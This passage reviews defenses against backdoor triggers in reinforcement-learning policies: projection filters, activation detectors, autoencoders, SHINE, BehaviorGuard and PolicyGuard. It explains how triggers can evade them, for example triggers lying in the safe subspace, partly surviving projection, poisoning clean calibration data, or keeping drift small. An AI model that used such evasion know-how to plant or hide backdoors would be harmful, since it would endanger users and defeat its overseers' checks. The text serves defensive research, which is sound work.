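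## Triggers that the projection cannot remove

The projection leaves any observation in the safe subspace unchanged, including scenes that never occur in clean play, so an attacker can use those scenes as triggers.

### Scenes in the safe subspace that never occur

Suppose a policy observes a traffic light as three numbers, one each for the red, amber and green lamps, with 1 for lit and 0 for dark. In clean operation the light shows one lamp or none, so the clean observations are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). These vary in all three directions, so the safe subspace is the whole space and the filter changes no observation, including (1, 0, 1), where red and green are lit together. An attacker can train a policy that behaves perfectly on the four clean observations and accelerates when it sees (1, 0, 1).

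The same gap exists for images. A subspace contains every weighted sum of its members. If it contains two Breakout screens, it also contains their average, a screen with two faint balls that never appears in the game.

In the planar example, the safe subspace was the horizontal axis, the true state was (3, 0.1), and the filter removed the trigger (0, 5). If the attacker adds (4, 5) instead, the unfiltered observation is (7, 5.1) and the filtered one is (7, 0). The filter removes the vertical part of the trigger but leaves the horizontal shift of 4, which is just enough to switch the action completely if the Lipschitz constant is 0.5. If clean states never go past 5 on the horizontal axis, the attacker can make the policy behave harmfully at 7.

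Uddin and colleagues measure how much of a trigger f the filter can remove by its energy fraction:

η = ‖Proj_E⊥ f‖ / ‖f‖

For (4, 5) the energy fraction η is 5/√41, or about 0.78. The subspace trigger assumption holds only if η = 1. Despite its name, η is a ratio of lengths, and a value close to 1 can leave much of the trigger in place. By Pythagoras, the surviving part has length √(1 − η²) · ‖f‖, so at η = 0.95 the filter still passes 31% of the trigger's length.

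The reasoning behind Theorem 4 also applies to triggers that the projection only partly removes. If the surviving part is never longer than κ, it changes the action probabilities by at most Lκ in total, and the attack can lower the value by at most a further Lκ/(1 − γ)². With L = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, κ must be below 0.02 to keep this extra loss below 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible value. The surviving part of the trigger (4, 5) has length 4, far above that limit.

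### A missing tile in Breakout

The missing tile that Vyas and colleagues used in Breakout is a trigger of this kind. The screen looks like ordinary play, but the game's mechanics make that arrangement of tiles nearly impossible. Tiles disappear throughout a normal game, so their pixels vary in clean play, and the change from a tile to a gap probably lies mostly in the safe subspace.

Vyas and colleagues varied the number of clean samples, then fixed it at 32,768 and varied the number of dimensions kept. No setting restored the agent's performance. The score rose slightly when the filter kept more than 25,000 of the 28,224 dimensions, but such a filter removes very little, so the rise is hardly a sign that the defense was starting to work.

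The missing tile violates the subspace trigger assumption, so the experiment does not refute the theorem. Vyas and colleagues object that the assumption leaves out realistic attackers, who would try to make a trigger blend into the scene. Their objection seems right, especially once attackers know about the filter, because an attacker who can run the environment can estimate the safe subspace as well as the defender can.

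### Looking inside the network

Vyas and colleagues instead look for the trigger in the policy network's activations, the numbers its neurons output. They tested this in MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. The trigger was a particular arrangement of lava squares. When the trigger was absent, the backdoored agent succeeded in about 95% of episodes, as did an agent trained without the backdoor.

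The detector uses the range of each of 64 neurons' activations over 10,000 clean episodes, leaving out the highest and lowest 2%. It counts how many activations in an episode fall outside these ranges and flags the episode if the count passes a threshold. The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.94.

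Another measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered episode gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Vyas and colleagues report a highest AUC of 0.96 in the introduction and 0.98 in the results.

These figures may overstate how well the detector would work in practice. Vyas and colleagues compared nine versions at 80 thresholds each, using triggered episodes that a real defender would not have. False alarms also matter more when attacks are rare. If one episode in 100 contains a trigger, a detector with these error rates raises about three false alarms for every correct one.

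Like the projection, the detector needs clean episodes, but it also needs access to the network's internals. It only raises an alarm, so the user needs a fallback, such as a human driver. Vyas and colleagues did not report testing it on the missing tile, so there is no direct comparison with the projection.

### Partial removal in mobile-network data

In July 2026, Uddin and colleagues published results for triggers that lie partly in the safe subspace. Their mobile-network agent observes eight measurements, such as download speed and signal strength, at each of the last 20 time steps, and chooses whether to maintain or degrade the quality of service. The filter keeps 20 of the resulting 160 dimensions.

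The researchers planted backdoors with four published attack methods and measured recovery, the share of the lost return that the defense restores. When they built the triggers to lie in the complement of the safe subspace, recovery was 100% for all four methods, as the algebra predicts.

They then removed the restriction:

| Attack | Energy fraction | Trigger length that survives (approx.) | Recovery with projection | Recovery with autoencoder |
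|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% | 100% |

Another of their tables gives 7.5% for SleeperNets instead of the 22.1% in this one, and they do not explain the difference. At either figure, the projection failed to recover most of the loss.

Uddin and colleagues conclude that the energy fraction is the only predictor of recovery. Four attacks are too few to establish that, and BadRL, the one that the filter defeated, was also the mildest. Without a defense, it reduced the return to about −2.2, while the others reduced it to between −4.6 and −4.8. The trigger's length must also matter. At an energy fraction of 98.5%, a trigger of length 1 leaves a remainder of length 0.17 in the observation, but a trigger of length 500 leaves one of length 86.

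The filter can also serve as a detector, because a large discarded part suggests a trigger. Detection was almost perfect for triggers in the complement, with AUCs between 0.98 and 1.00, but the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.62 for the three unrestricted triggers that the filter failed to remove. Some triggered observations even had a smaller discarded part than clean ones, so they would have looked less suspicious to an operator watching this signal.

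### Filtering with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Uddin and colleagues trained one on clean telemetry, compressing the input to 24 numbers, and gave the agent the rebuilt observations. This recovered 94.7% to 100% of the lost return (last column of the table).

A projection leaves every point in a flat subspace unchanged. An autoencoder can learn a curved set that fits the clean observations more closely. Given the traffic light with red and green both lit, it might return a light with only one of them lit.

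The autoencoder might return a green light when the true light is red. The telemetry test would rarely reveal such an error, because almost any normal-looking observation, even a wrong one, should lead the agent to avoid the action that always incurs a penalty. In Breakout, by contrast, the autoencoder would have to put the ball in the right place.

Theorem 4 does not cover this method, because its proof needs the filter to be linear. An attacker might be able to find triggers that the autoencoder reproduces faithfully.

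### Getting clean data

All of these filters depend on clean data. In the earlier example, three sensors have variances of 4, 1 and 0. If a tenth of the calibration samples contain a trigger of size 5 on the third sensor, the average square of its reading is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, which is more than the second sensor's 1. A defender who keeps two dimensions will then keep the trigger's direction and discard the second sensor.

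Uddin and colleagues tested the same level of contamination. The contamination cut recovery from 99.9% to 0% for the unrestricted BadRL trigger, but raised it from 0% to 33% for Q-Incept. Triggers constructed to lie in the complement remained fully removable.

Yuan and colleagues doubt that users can get a clean environment. They argue that defending a self-driving car would require a simulator of real roads and traffic. Few users could build one, so a specialist company would have to, and attackers could also use the simulator once the company released it.

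Bharti and colleagues give the example of a buyer who test drives the car in an enclosed facility. This is a partial answer, since a fence can keep the attacker out. But the filter treats anything that did not vary on the track as part of the complement. If no pedestrians appeared there, it could later erase much of a pedestrian from the camera image. A video game or a single factory machine is easier to isolate and to sample fully. Uddin and colleagues similarly suggest that a phone network operator could run the agent in a controlled test cell before putting it into service.

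### Other agents and continuous actions

In competitive games, an opponent's moves can be the trigger. The projection also removes a trigger that unfolds over many steps, as long as each piece lies in the complement of the safe subspace, because Bharti and colleagues' trigger function can depend on the whole history. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) is therefore a little too narrow in describing the projection as a defense mainly against one-step changes to the observation, and not directly applicable to triggers that extend over time.

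The projection cannot remove a trigger that consists of an opponent's moves, because those moves change the true state. The opponent also moves in normal play, so the directions that describe its position and posture belong to the safe subspace. A filter that removed those directions would leave the agent unable to see its opponent.

Yuan and colleagues also object that the method applies only to discrete actions, such as left and right, and not to continuous ones, such as a steering angle. This objection applies more to the theorem than to the filter. The filter changes only the input, so a user could put it in front of any policy. The theorem assumes a finite set of actions and measures smoothness by the change in their probabilities. For a policy that outputs a single steering angle, the proof would need a different condition that also limits how much a small error in the angle can reduce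 the policy's value.

### Defenses with other limits

Several later defenses avoid some of these limits but have others:

| Defense | What the defender needs | Covers triggers made of another agent's actions | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Clean environment | No | Filters every observation |
| SHINE | Runs in which the attack succeeded; resources to retrain | Yes | Finds the trigger and retrains the policy |
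| BehaviorGuard | Clean runs; the policy's action probabilities | Yes | Replaces suspicious actions |
| PolicyGuard | Clean environment | Yes | Flags suspicious steps |
| Plan2Cleanse | Simulator | Yes | Searches for triggers and replans around them |

SHINE, a method by Yuan and colleagues, starts with runs from the environment where the agent operates, which may contain triggers. It identifies the time steps that contributed most to the agent's failures, then the parts of the observation that drove the agent's actions at those steps. It treats these parts as the trigger and retrains the policy to act well when they appear, while keeping its behavior on clean observations close to the original.

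SHINE requires no clean environment, but it works only after an attack has done damage. In Pong, 20 failed runs and 180 successful ones were enough, but for a car, 20 failed runs could mean 20 crashes. SHINE also assumes that there is only one backdoor and that any trigger added to the observation has a fixed shape and location.

Yuan and colleagues prove that retraining does not lower the policy's value in the environment used for retraining, which includes the triggers. They also prove that the policy's value in the clean environment changes by at most a constant times the largest KL divergence over clean states, where KL divergence measures the difference between the old and new action probabilities. The practical algorithm limits the average divergence instead of the largest, so these results apply to an idealized version of it.

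SHINE's guarantee is weaker than Theorem 4 because it compares the retrained policy with the backdoored policy under attack, whereas Theorem 4 compares the sanitized policy with the optimal one. In the toy environment, the attacked agent earned 1 when it could have earned 99, and a retrained agent that still earned 1 would satisfy SHINE's guarantee. Theorem 4 also covers triggers that the attacker designs later, if they lie in the complement. SHINE's guarantee covers only the environment used for retraining, but it does not depend on the subspace trigger assumption.

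Yu and colleagues got strong results with SHINE, but Chen and colleagues could not reproduce its reported performance, even with the official code and advice from its first author. They did get the projection to work well. In their Breakout test, the policy with the projection scored 21.46 with or without the trigger, while the undefended policy scored 22.93 without the trigger. That is a loss of about 6%, whereas Yu and colleagues found a loss of about half. Chen and colleagues' own method, Plan2Cleanse, uses a simulator to search for inputs that make the policy fail. They acknowledge that this search can miss rare triggers.

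BehaviorGuard ignores the observation and watches the policy's output. From clean runs, Yu and colleagues record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each action's probability p. At every step they compute a drift score:

½ · Σ ((p − μ)/σ)²

If an action usually has a probability of 0.3, give or take 0.1, and the policy gives it 0.9, that action alone adds 18 to the score. When the score exceeds its normal range for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing half of the policy's actions, each with the most common action at the same time step in clean runs.

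This defense can handle triggers that no linear filter would remove, but its five-step delay makes it a poor choice against an attack that needs only one step, like the one in the toy environment. The replacement action also depends on the time step, not the current state. That evidently works in Atari games, but a car should not steer according to what it usually does 400 steps into a trip. Yu and colleagues note that the clean records may need updating when conditions change, and they have not yet tested the defense against attackers who deliberately keep the drift small.

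PolicyGuard, which Guo and Huang published in June 2026, checks for unfamiliar combinations of observation and action. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, to 20,000 clean episodes, then flags steps during deployment where the uncertainty is high. It does not need the network's internals or its action probabilities, so it can detect even a backdoor that the attacker has written as a separate program and attached to a clean policy.

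The average AUC was 0.856 for triggers in the observation and 0.859 for triggers made of an opponent's actions. Guo and Huang also tried training backdoors whose harmful actions would look familiar to the model. The policy learned these backdoors only when the attacker poisoned more than 40% of the training data, and it then played noticeably worse in clean games and its uncertainty rose.

PolicyGuard detects triggered steps but does not provide an alternative action. In a Breakout test against Q-Incept, it caught about 80% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. A system that handed control to a human at every alarm would do so about once every ten steps even with no attacker present.
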